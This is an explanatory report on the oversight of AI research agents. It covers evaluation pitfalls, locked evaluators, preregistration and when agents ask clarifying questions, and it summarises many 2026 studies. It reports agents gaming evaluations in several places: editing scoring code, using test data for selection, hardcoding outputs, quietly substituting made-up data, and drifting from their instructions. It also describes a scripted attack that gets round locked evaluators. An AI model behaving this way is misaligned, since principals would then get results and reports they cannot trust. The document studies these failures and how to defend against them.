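A new method will look better if the agent tunes it for hours and runs the old one with default settings. In *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), four agents tried to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, with eight GPUs and 12 hours per run. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by 10.4% on average, almost entirely through routine engineering such as adjusting the learning rate, enlarging the model or training it for longer. An agent that made such adjustments only to the new method could report a similar gain for an idea that contributes nothing. It should therefore give both methods the same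 tuning budget. Before tuning, it should check that it can reproduce the baseline's published score, which Zhong and colleagues required before they accepted a benchmark.

The *random seed* determines things like a model's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed get different scores. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations too high, as with the repeated leaderboard submissions, so reporting it adds about

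1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9 points

with no real improvement. If the old and new methods both average 90.0%, an agent that reports one run of the old method and the best of 20 runs of the new one will typically report 90.0% against 90.9%. The new method will come out ahead 20 times out of 21, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the highest. Averaging solves the problem. With 20 seeds for each method, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.3 points between the averages.

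During training, the software saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and the agent has to pick one. Picking by test score inflates the result, just as picking the luckiest seed does, and for the same reason. The agent can safely pick by validation score, but it should then report the test score, because the chosen checkpoint's validation score will tend to be too high.

### Prompts, judges and the end of the run

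A language model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt and with decoding settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. In the email study the prompt is only a tool, so the agent can try several on the validation set, as long as both methods get the same number of attempts. If the study is about how a model behaves, the prompt is part of what the study measures, and the agent should run several defensible wordings.

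Some outputs, such as a reply to a complaint, have no single right answer, and researchers often use another language model as a judge to grade them. The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. Prasad and colleagues set one task that contained only random noise, so the honest answer was that there was nothing to predict. Two judge models classed 11.7% and 21.0% of the runs on it as cheating. The agent should fix the judge's version and prompt before grading, and check its grades against a sample of human ones. Replacing the judge after seeing the scores changes the metric, so the agent should keep reporting the old judge's scores as well.

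The stopping rule in the brief should prevent the agent from stopping at the first good score, which is another way of picking a lucky run. The report should also state how many runs there were. The agent can leave a run ruined by a bug out of the average, as long as it lists the run and the reason.

### Four tests of automated research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests how two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, handle four of these choices. It uses a task invented so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject".

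In the test of benchmark selection, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and ranged from very easy to very hard. They could see the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. Agent Laboratory used the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs that made a selection, although the order changed every time. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when it could not see the previous scores.

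To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. No method can score much above 80% or 70% on such labels without seeing them, so a higher score would suggest that the system had looked at them. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory did so in 20 runs each. But The AI Scientist v2 subsampled the data or made up a new dataset in five of its runs, and reported 100% accuracy in three of those. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and made-up data in another, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it. According to the log, it made up the data to speed up training or prototyping. This would have been harmless during debugging, but the system used the same data for its final result.

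Luo and colleagues tested metric choice by offering agents two equally valid versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to items with many shapes and the other to items with many colours. They flipped labels so that one version looked worse. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, even when it looked worse. When they listed the colour version first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape version, which happened to look better, but three runs are too few to tell a motive from chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither version in 16 of 40 runs and used another metric, such as the F1 score or the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. The choices were largely arbitrary, but the principal would still have received a different metric from the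 one in the instructions.

The last test was about which runs the systems select. For each project, Luo and colleagues took five experiments with the same ranking on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score, and let each system's own selection mechanism choose again. A mechanism that ignored test scores would have chosen as before. Over 200 trials per condition, both shifted:

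| Selected experiment | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

These are older systems, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, so the exact rates probably don't apply to today's agents. But newer agents still misuse test data when they can reach it. In a 2026 pilot, Zhong and colleagues gave agents the original code and data for 12 scientific tasks. On five of them, agents severely gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting only a favourable part of the test set, using test errors to guide model selection, or writing the final outputs directly into the code.

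### How agents respond to a flawed design

In the *shadow evaluation* by Kirgis and colleagues, where agents took on the questions of two unpublished papers, the agents were more honest but still showed poor judgement. The original researchers gave the two papers by Claude Opus 4.8 overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented any results. They attribute the poor papers to five failures:

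1. The agents misjudged how good research has to be to merit publication.
2. They responded uncreatively to flaws in the research design.
3. They did not abandon approaches that were failing.
4. They kept poor track of time and money.
5. They followed their instructions less and less as the run went on, which Kirgis and colleagues call *instruction drift*.

Agents can drift from their instructions, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a written brief. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, both agents acknowledged the rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both exceeded the page limit, and one never used its credit for the best reviewing tool. The researchers think the agents lost instructions when they condensed their context to make room for more. An agent could lose an instruction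 such as "ask before changing the sample" in the same way, so it should reread the brief at each important choice.

The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later named, such as hand-picked examples. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but never rethought the data or the method, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. When a flaw is fundamental, someone has to decide whether to redesign the study or abandon it, and adding a caveat only postpones that decision. If the same criticism recurs after a revision, the agent should take it to the principal while there is still enough budget to change course.

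Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and its experiments were again too small. It did register its hypotheses and report a negative result. The evidence covers only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the reviewers criticised the basic choice of data and experiments, which more time would probably not have fixed.

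### Locked evaluators, hidden test sets and experiment cards

Since an agent may lose track of written rules, the principal should build the most important ones into the software, for example by locking the evaluation code. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran agents based on two small language models on three machine-learning tasks. In half of the ordinary runs, the agent tried to change the code that calculates or reports the score, although nobody had told it to. When the software instead calculated the score from a clean copy outside the agent's workspace, these edits had no effect. With this safeguard, the median run took 25 to 31% longer. The rate of attempts may differ for stronger agents, and Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the reason.

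Locking the code is not enough by itself. Atinafu and Cohen also wrote a scripted attack that could train on the test labels when they locked only the evaluator, and could rewrite the evaluator when they blocked only the test data. It failed only when they did both. Zhong and colleagues used both safeguards in their main experiment, where the agent could not read the test set and a separate agent calculated the scores. AI auditors that had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot flagged none of the main experiment's runs.

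Even a hidden test set loses its value if the agent gets a score from it after every attempt, because the agent can keep whatever happens to score well. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate data to guide the search and to pick the winner. The agent trains on 80% of the labelled data. Another program scores each attempt on a hidden 10% and returns only the score. After the search, the program picks the winner on a different 10%. Neither step uses the real test set. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents improve control policies, similarly uses 16 hidden cases to choose the checkpoint and 32 others for the final score.

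These measures protect the score, but the agent can still change the hypothesis. If the new fine-tuning method doesn't improve accuracy, the agent might decide that the study was really about speed. *Experiment cards* prevent this by pairing each experiment's prediction with its outcome in a record that cannot be edited. For the email study, the prediction might be "the new method beats the tuned baseline by at least one point, averaged over 20 seeds". *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes how a research system for simulated four-legged robots uses these cards. The system refuted one of its own hypotheses and could not rewrite the prediction afterwards.

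A fixed plan can do the same for a whole study. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human intervention. The system converts each proposal into an ordered list of steps, and separate software gives the agent one step at a time so that the agent can't quietly add experiments or change the success criteria. Human reviewers still found narrow experiments and integrity problems in the papers. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) lists drift during implementation among six problems that recurred in four attempts at autonomous research, three of which failed.

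### Preregistering experiments on language models

Experiments on how language models behave often have no test set to hold out, because the model's answers are the data. An agent can also rerun these experiments for pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 specifications, which varied the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could truthfully report consistent anchoring in three models from different families without readers knowing that most other specifications gave a different answer.

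Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for such experiments. Researchers state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the decoding settings and the limit on retries. They also state how they will handle refusals and unreadable answers, and which judge model and judging prompt they will use. They disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, since they may have chosen the registered prompt because it gave the result they expected. An agent can fill in most of the template from its logs.

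Ordinary preregistration is weaker here than in a study of people, because the researcher can try the experiment on an available model before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that the researcher develop the experiment on current models, then register the full procedure and the criteria for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released after registration counts, because nobody could have tuned the prompts to that model.

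They tested this on two questions with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. The first was what share of peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which is presumably zero. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. They counted a result as a false finding if it reached 3% on the first question or 53% on the second. The next model did not reproduce 73.9% of the false findings on the first question and 72.7% on the second. In a preregistered test on a model released later, six of seven false findings disappeared.

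The calorie figure is less impressive than it looks. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to repeat in about 69% of cases. Some of the false findings may therefore have come from luck rather than the prompt, although the protocol helps against both.

The main drawback is having to wait for the next model. The principal should also approve the list of qualifying models, since it determines which models the conclusion is about. If the principal can't wait, they can substitute an existing model that is kept out of the agent's reach and used only for the final run.

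## Whether current agents notice that a choice needs a decision

An instruction to stop and ask only works if the agent realises that it applies. The agent has to notice that the brief leaves a choice open, judge that the choice matters, and then ask about it or flag it in its report.

Suppose the charity in the tutoring trial had written only "find out whether tutoring raised scores". One agent might assume this means reading scores and never consider maths. Another might see both the reading and maths columns in the file but assume they will give the same answer. A third might write in its working notes that the brief is ambiguous, pick reading, and submit a report that doesn't mention maths. The charity would get the same report from all three, but the first agent needs a reminder to look for open choices, the second a materiality test, and the third an instruction to tell the charity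 about the ambiguity.

### Two columns that could both be the target

The closest evidence comes from data science. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) takes 112 prediction tasks in the style of Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, and adds an ambiguous version of each. The brief leaves open what to predict in 51 of these versions and how the predictions will be scored in the other 61.

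The target in one original task is the number of bikes rented each hour, stored in a column called "count". In the twin, the researchers renamed this column val_1, gave the other columns meaningless names, and added a decoy called val_2. They built the decoy by scoring each row on columns only weakly related to rentals, then assigning the real rental counts to rows in order of score. The decoy therefore has exactly the same distribution as the real target but relates differently to the other columns. They also added noise to make the two columns about equally easy to predict. Six ways of guessing which column was the real target, from statistical comparisons to asking a strong language model, were right 49 to 63% of the time across the 51 tasks, which is not clearly better than chance.

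The other 61 twins keep the original data but omit the metric from the brief. In one task, the agent has to predict whether aerial photos show a cactus. In the original brief, the score depends on how well the predicted probabilities rank the photos. The twin's brief mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure", so the agent can't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes/no answers.

Five models attempted the original tasks, the twins, and the twins with one question allowed. Before asking, the agent could explore the data but not fit a model. It then wrote a question of up to 50 words, and another model, which knew the intended target or metric, answered only what the agent had literally asked. These are the results for the tasks with two possible targets, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

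| Model | Predicted a wrong target | Score, clear brief | Score, ambiguous brief | Score, ambiguous brief and one question | Reasoning or code names the ambiguity | Final answer flags the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 42% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 2% | 0% |
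| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 30% | 4% |

The agents' failure to say they were guessing is a bigger problem than the wrong targets they chose. They had no way to know which column was right, so anyone who guessed would have been wrong about half the time. Stoisser and colleagues counted a choice as flagged if the final answer invited the user to change it, as in "I assumed X; let me know if you wanted Y". GPT-5.4 did this in 4% of its runs and the other models never did. Asking one question recovered between 60% (GPT-5.4 Nano) and 89% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the lost score, so the agents could use the missing information once they had it.

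The models failed for different reasons. Gemini 3 Flash named the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64% of its runs, so it often noticed the problem without raising it with the user. In 75% of its final answers it stated which target it had used, but did not invite the user to choose another. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano almost never named the ambiguity, although about half of their runs contained a vague aside about it. In the bike-rental task, Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the two columns were casual and registered customers, added them together and predicted the sum. Its score fell from 0.94 to 0.69, and returned to 0.94 when it could ask.

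In a real project, the column names would usually offer more guidance, and the brief would often have several gaps rather than one. No real colleague is as available or as truthful as the model that answered the questions, so the recovered scores are probably optimistic, though a colleague could answer more than one question. The agents had no way to ask questions in the main condition, which partly explains why they didn't raise the choice while working, but they could still have flagged it at the end.

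People do leave out such details when they write to research agents. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected the queries that three junior researchers sent to a literature-search agent over two weeks. The researchers rewrote 203 queries after seeing an answer, and 176 of the rewrites added missing information, such as a time period, a technical term or the criteria for a comparison. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents often missed the gap, or noticed it and carried on without asking. Their answers covered less of what the original question required. But for DR Tulu and GPT-5.4, the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues checked, the sources supported the claims about as well as before, so a principal who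 checked only the citations would not have noticed the problem.

### Needless questions and missed ones

Allowing the agent to ask creates the opposite risk, that it asks when the brief is clear. Stoisser and colleagues compared two instructions. The permissive one told the agent that it could ask one question or write "NONE". The conservative one added that it should ask only if the brief and the data could not settle the matter, and that needless questions carried a penalty. Each cell in the table gives the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, followed by the share of clear ones, so a perfect agent would score 100 / 0.

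| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

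With the permissive instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked every time, so the fact that it asked did not indicate whether the brief had a gap. On clear tasks with a stated target, 88% of its questions were about matters of taste. The conservative instruction removed nearly all the needless questions, but with it GPT-5.4 also asked no questions on the tasks with a missing metric.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask. This seems right for most of the models but a little too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which under the conservative instruction asked on 94% of the ambiguous target tasks, 70% of the ambiguous metric tasks and none of the clear ones. The same instruction can therefore work well with one model and badly with another. A principal could check how an agent responds to an instruction by first giving it a few small tasks, some with a deliberate gap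 and some without.

### Gaps that don't stop the work

Under the conservative instruction, every model asked less often about a missing metric than about an unclear target. One likely reason is that an agent has to pick a target column before it can write modelling code, but the software's default metric lets it train a model without choosing one. When the metric was missing and the agents could not ask, Gemini 3 Flash hinted at the gap in 9% of its runs, and the other four models never mentioned it in their reasoning.

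Unclear metrics did less damage than unclear targets. Scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, and the agents optimised for the wrong metric in 5% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 18% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of runs. In one such run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed. It submitted yes/no answers where the hidden metric needed probabilities, and scored 0.34 instead of 0.59. Stoisser and colleagues also count runs in which the agent submitted a constant or copied a baseline, which raises the silent failure rate to 16–62%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 33% of its runs whether or not it could ask about the metric, so ambiguity probably wasn't the cause.

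In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. They wrote seven versions of 48 computer tasks, one complete and six in which the goal, some context or a constraint was either vague or missing. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 in four *harnesses*, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of an answer by giving each run that asked a question the same agent's average result on the complete version. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a constraint was missing. The agents finished 14% of the tasks when the goal was missing, compared with 78% when a constraint was missing, which was about as many as with complete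 instructions, but they broke the unstated constraint every time.

An agent is unlikely to follow a rule it has never seen, so that last result is partly due to the study's design. Tasks with vague constraints are a fairer test. The agents still finished 72% of them, but followed the intended rules in only 47% of runs.

This is a problem for research, because most methodological choices don't stop the work either. A regression runs whether or not the agent clusters the standard errors, and a filter that drops people without jobs still produces a tidy dataset. The principal can make such gaps harder to miss by requiring the agent to fill in a short form before it starts. The form covers the target, sample, metric and decision rule, and the agent marks each entry as "stated in the brief" or "my assumption". *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for this. It tested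 several ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on office tasks, and the agents that had to write an explicit plan asked the most questions.

### Judging whether a gap matters

An agent that always asks or never asks shows no judgement, so a test of judgement has to establish which gaps matter. To do this, Pu and colleagues deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and ran agents on the incomplete versions. They called a gap *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if every attempt succeeded in the same way. This is much like the tutoring trial's numerical materiality test, but applied to the brief instead of the analysis. Their final set has 285 incomplete tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

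Claude Opus 4.5 solved every tool-use task in at least one of three attempts when it had full information. When information was missing, it solved 47% of them, or 78% if it could ask a simulated user questions. On software repairs, being able to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%.

The models differed greatly in how often they asked:

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Software repair |
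|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

A fifth of the tool-use tasks had only a benign gap. Since GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at tool-use tasks, it must have asked in at least 85% of its attempts at the benign ones. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on software repairs, although 31 of those 100 tasks were outcome-critical. The rates also depend on the set-up. In a sample of the same office tasks, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question typically came about halfway through the work.

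Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed some judgement about which questions to ask when Pu and colleagues changed how they described the user. In 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, it asked 266 questions when the user was described as a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive. That is 53% fewer questions, but the benefit from asking, measured by the share of intermediate steps completed, fell by only 35%, so the questions it dropped were on average less useful than the ones it kept.

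### Several gaps, found along the way

An agent can't ask about everything at the start, because some gaps only become visible once it is working. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks with such gaps, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Annotators hid three to five "blockers" in each task, for a total of 1,131. For example, a query may ask for "quick pit stops" without defining quick. Missing information accounts for 42% of the blockers, ambiguous requests for 36% and contradictions for 22%. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database but 11% when it could only read the task, so even careful questions before the run would have missed most of them.

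The agent can put questions to a simulated human, who supplies the missing information if the question is about a real blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues measure *recall*, the share of blockers that the agent resolves, and *precision*, the share of its questions that are about a real blocker. They combine the two in a single score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

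An agent that finds four of five blockers with 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of only 14.5%. The score therefore penalises needless questions as well as missed ones. These are the results for the database queries, where "solved" means solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
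|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

On software repairs, none of the four models solved more than 9.4% of the tasks when it had to ask for missing information, and none found more than 36% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they guess the missing details with confidence.

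The fall from 91% to 39% makes Claude Opus 4.6 look worse at asking than it is, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every blocker. If it had a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently of the others, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to the actual 39%. A study with many open choices poses the same difficulty, since missing one can change the conclusion.

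The failures again differ by model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing. In 45% of the runs where Claude Opus 4.6 departed from what the user wanted, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

### Newer models and stronger instructions

Models released since mid-2026 do much better on these tasks. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 is first with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%, Grok 4.7 with 76%, GPT-6 Astra with 65% and Gemini 4 Argon with 62%. The scores appear to be the share of all 300 tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 once led on this measure with 24% and now has 38%, so some of the rise may come from changes in the testing. Still, agents could solve at most 5% of the tasks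 without asking, so the leading models must be finding most of the blockers.

However, a principal usually gets one attempt, not three. A 77% success rate over three attempts could mean anything from 39 to 77% on a single attempt, depending on whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. The ranking doesn't show how many needless questions the agents asked. Blockers are also easier to recognise than a doubtful covariate, because each has one correct answer and the agent can't succeed without finding it.

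The instructions for these tests tell the agent that a knowledgeable human is available, and without such encouragement agents may ask much less. In AM-Bench, the average rate of asking was 8.5 to 10.7% in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents with their standard settings. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved only 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 only 3%, partly because some products discourage or block questions once the agent has finished planning.

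Stronger instructions raised these figures to 53% for Codex and 15% for Claude Code. Codex did best when told that it must ask and would fail otherwise. Claude Code did better when told not to infer answers from the existing code. The equivalent in a research brief would be a rule against inferring the primary outcome from the columns in the file. Both agents still did far worse than when they had full information.

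### Training agents to ask

Instructions mostly change how often a model asks questions, and may not improve their timing or wording. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports experiments in which models relying on prompting alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Several groups have therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour so that it does more of it.

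Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on HiL-Bench tasks. A question about a real blocker earned 0.3 points and an irrelevant or repeated one cost 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received the share of blockers it had found. Leaving that final reward aside, a question pays off on average if

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0

where p is the chance that it hits a real blocker, so the model should ask whenever p is above 25%. A trainer who valued the human's time more highly could raise the penalty to 0.3, which would move the threshold to 50%.

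After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model found more blockers, asked fewer unnecessary questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software repairs, and vice versa, so it had learned more than a list of typical gaps. Thirty tasks is a small test, but the transfer is encouraging for research agents because nobody could write training tasks for every method.

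This approach needs a list of the real gaps in each task. Li and colleagues instead reward a question according to how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log p(correct answer | query and reply) − log p(correct answer | query)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. If the probability doesn't change, the gain is zero. This reward teaches the model how to ask, and a separate reward or penalty, based on whether the query was ambiguous, teaches it when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a similar measure, the shift in the model's beliefs towards what the user wants.

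*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes closest to teaching materiality. It values each question by its expected effect on the user's final outcome and trains with simulated users whose patience varies, so the model has to save its questions for what matters most. In tests with simulated and real users, the results came closer to what users wanted, and the improvement came from better interaction rather than better guessing.

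These rewards work best when a computer can score the outcome, which is often impossible for a methodological choice. If the reward depended on the estimate, an agent would get no reward for asking whether to use reading or maths when both tests gave the same number. To train agents to ask such questions, researchers would have to label the choices that change what a result means, much as the HiL-Bench annotators catalogued the gaps in databases and code.

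## When to ask and what an interruption costs

An agent that has recognised an open choice should ask the principal about it when the answer would, on average, improve the decision enough to justify taking the principal's time. Decision theorists call this average improvement the *value of information*.

### What an answer is worth

The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the theory in a 1966 article, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. His example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Put into pounds, the company's cost could be anything up to £1 million and the lowest rival bid anything up to £2 million, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is £1.25 million, which earns £281,000 on average. A clairvoyant who told the company its own cost in advance would add £10,000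 to that average, and one who told it the lowest rival bid would add £281,000. Knowing the rival bid is worth far more because the company can bid just below it. Each figure is also the most that the company should pay for real research into the same question, since no researcher is as reliable as a clairvoyant.

An agent can use a simpler version. It has a default option, which it will take if it doesn't ask, and it should ask if

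p × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the default is wrong
- L is the loss that an answer would still prevent
- c is the cost of the question, in the same units as L

Suppose a hospital manager asks an agent whether text-message reminders have reduced missed appointments (the numbers here are invented). The brief leaves open whether an appointment counts as missed if the patient cancels an hour beforehand. By default, the agent will count only patients who never cancelled, but there is a 30% chance that the manager also wants to count late cancellations. A statistician will spend ten hours checking the work as the agent produces it. If the definition is wrong, the manager will notice in the final report, and the statistician will have to start again. Asking would take 0.4 hours of the manager's time, mostly to recall the details of the study, and save an expected 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours of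 the statistician's time, so the agent should ask.

An agent deciding whether to ask should consider how much time a mistake would waste, as well as how likely it is. If the agent has a 50% chance of picking the wrong chart layout and the manager could fix it in half an hour, an answer saves 15 minutes on average. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has the wrong year's data, and the mistake would waste 40 hours, an answer saves two hours on average.

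The rule assumes that the answer is correct. If the manager's answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, following it reduces the expected loss by two hours, from three to one. An answer with a 30% chance of being wrong doesn't reduce the loss at all, because it is no more reliable than the default. A manager usually knows which appointments the study is meant to count, but may know less than the agent about how to cluster standard errors.

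### Software that decides whether to ask

*Mixed-initiative* systems are programs in which either the user or the software can take the lead. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes one called LookOut, which Microsoft Research built for the email program Outlook. When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that they want to schedule a meeting. It then does nothing, asks, or opens the calendar, depending on which has the highest expected value. With these invented values, where 1 is the best outcome, LookOut would ask if the probability was between 27% and 78%:

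| LookOut's response | User wants the calendar | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

A question is more of a nuisance when the user is concentrating on something else. If both values for asking are lowered by 0.2 to reflect this, the range in which asking is the best choice shrinks to between 45% and 56%.

Language models can make a similar calculation. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. The model drafts several multiple-choice or yes/no questions and estimates how each possible answer would change those probabilities. It then asks the question whose expected gain most exceeds the burden of asking, or acts if no question is worth asking. Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini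 2.5 Flash on tasks such as guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease and recommending a flight. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives keeps asking until the model is confident enough, without accounting for how much more a wrong diagnosis matters than a wrong guess about an animal.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same rule but bases the cost on message length. A message has no cost up to a word limit, after which the cost rises steadily until the message reaches twice that limit. The user's reply counts as well as the agent's question. This seems sensible for methodological questions, which can take a page to explain.

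Both methods depend on the model's list of possibilities. If the agent never considers that late cancellations might count, it will set p to zero and not ask.

### The same question later in the work

The value of an answer falls as the agent builds on its guess. Gulati and colleagues express this as an upper limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of the information at time t, and C(t) is the share of the work already committed to the guess. In the hospital study, the answer is worth three hours at the start and 1.5 hours when half the work is committed. When 90% is committed, only one of the statistician's ten hours can still be saved, so the answer is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 hours, less than the 0.4 hours that asking takes. Once more than about 87% of the work is committed, asking takes more time than the answer is worth.

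The actual value may be below the limit, because adapting finished work also takes effort and can cause new errors. In one experiment, agents learned halfway through a budget report that its figures should be in thousands, and they sometimes introduced rounding errors when converting them.

C(t) depends on what the agent has done, not on how long it has been working. Spending a day linking appointments to reminders doesn't commit the agent to either definition, because both require that work.

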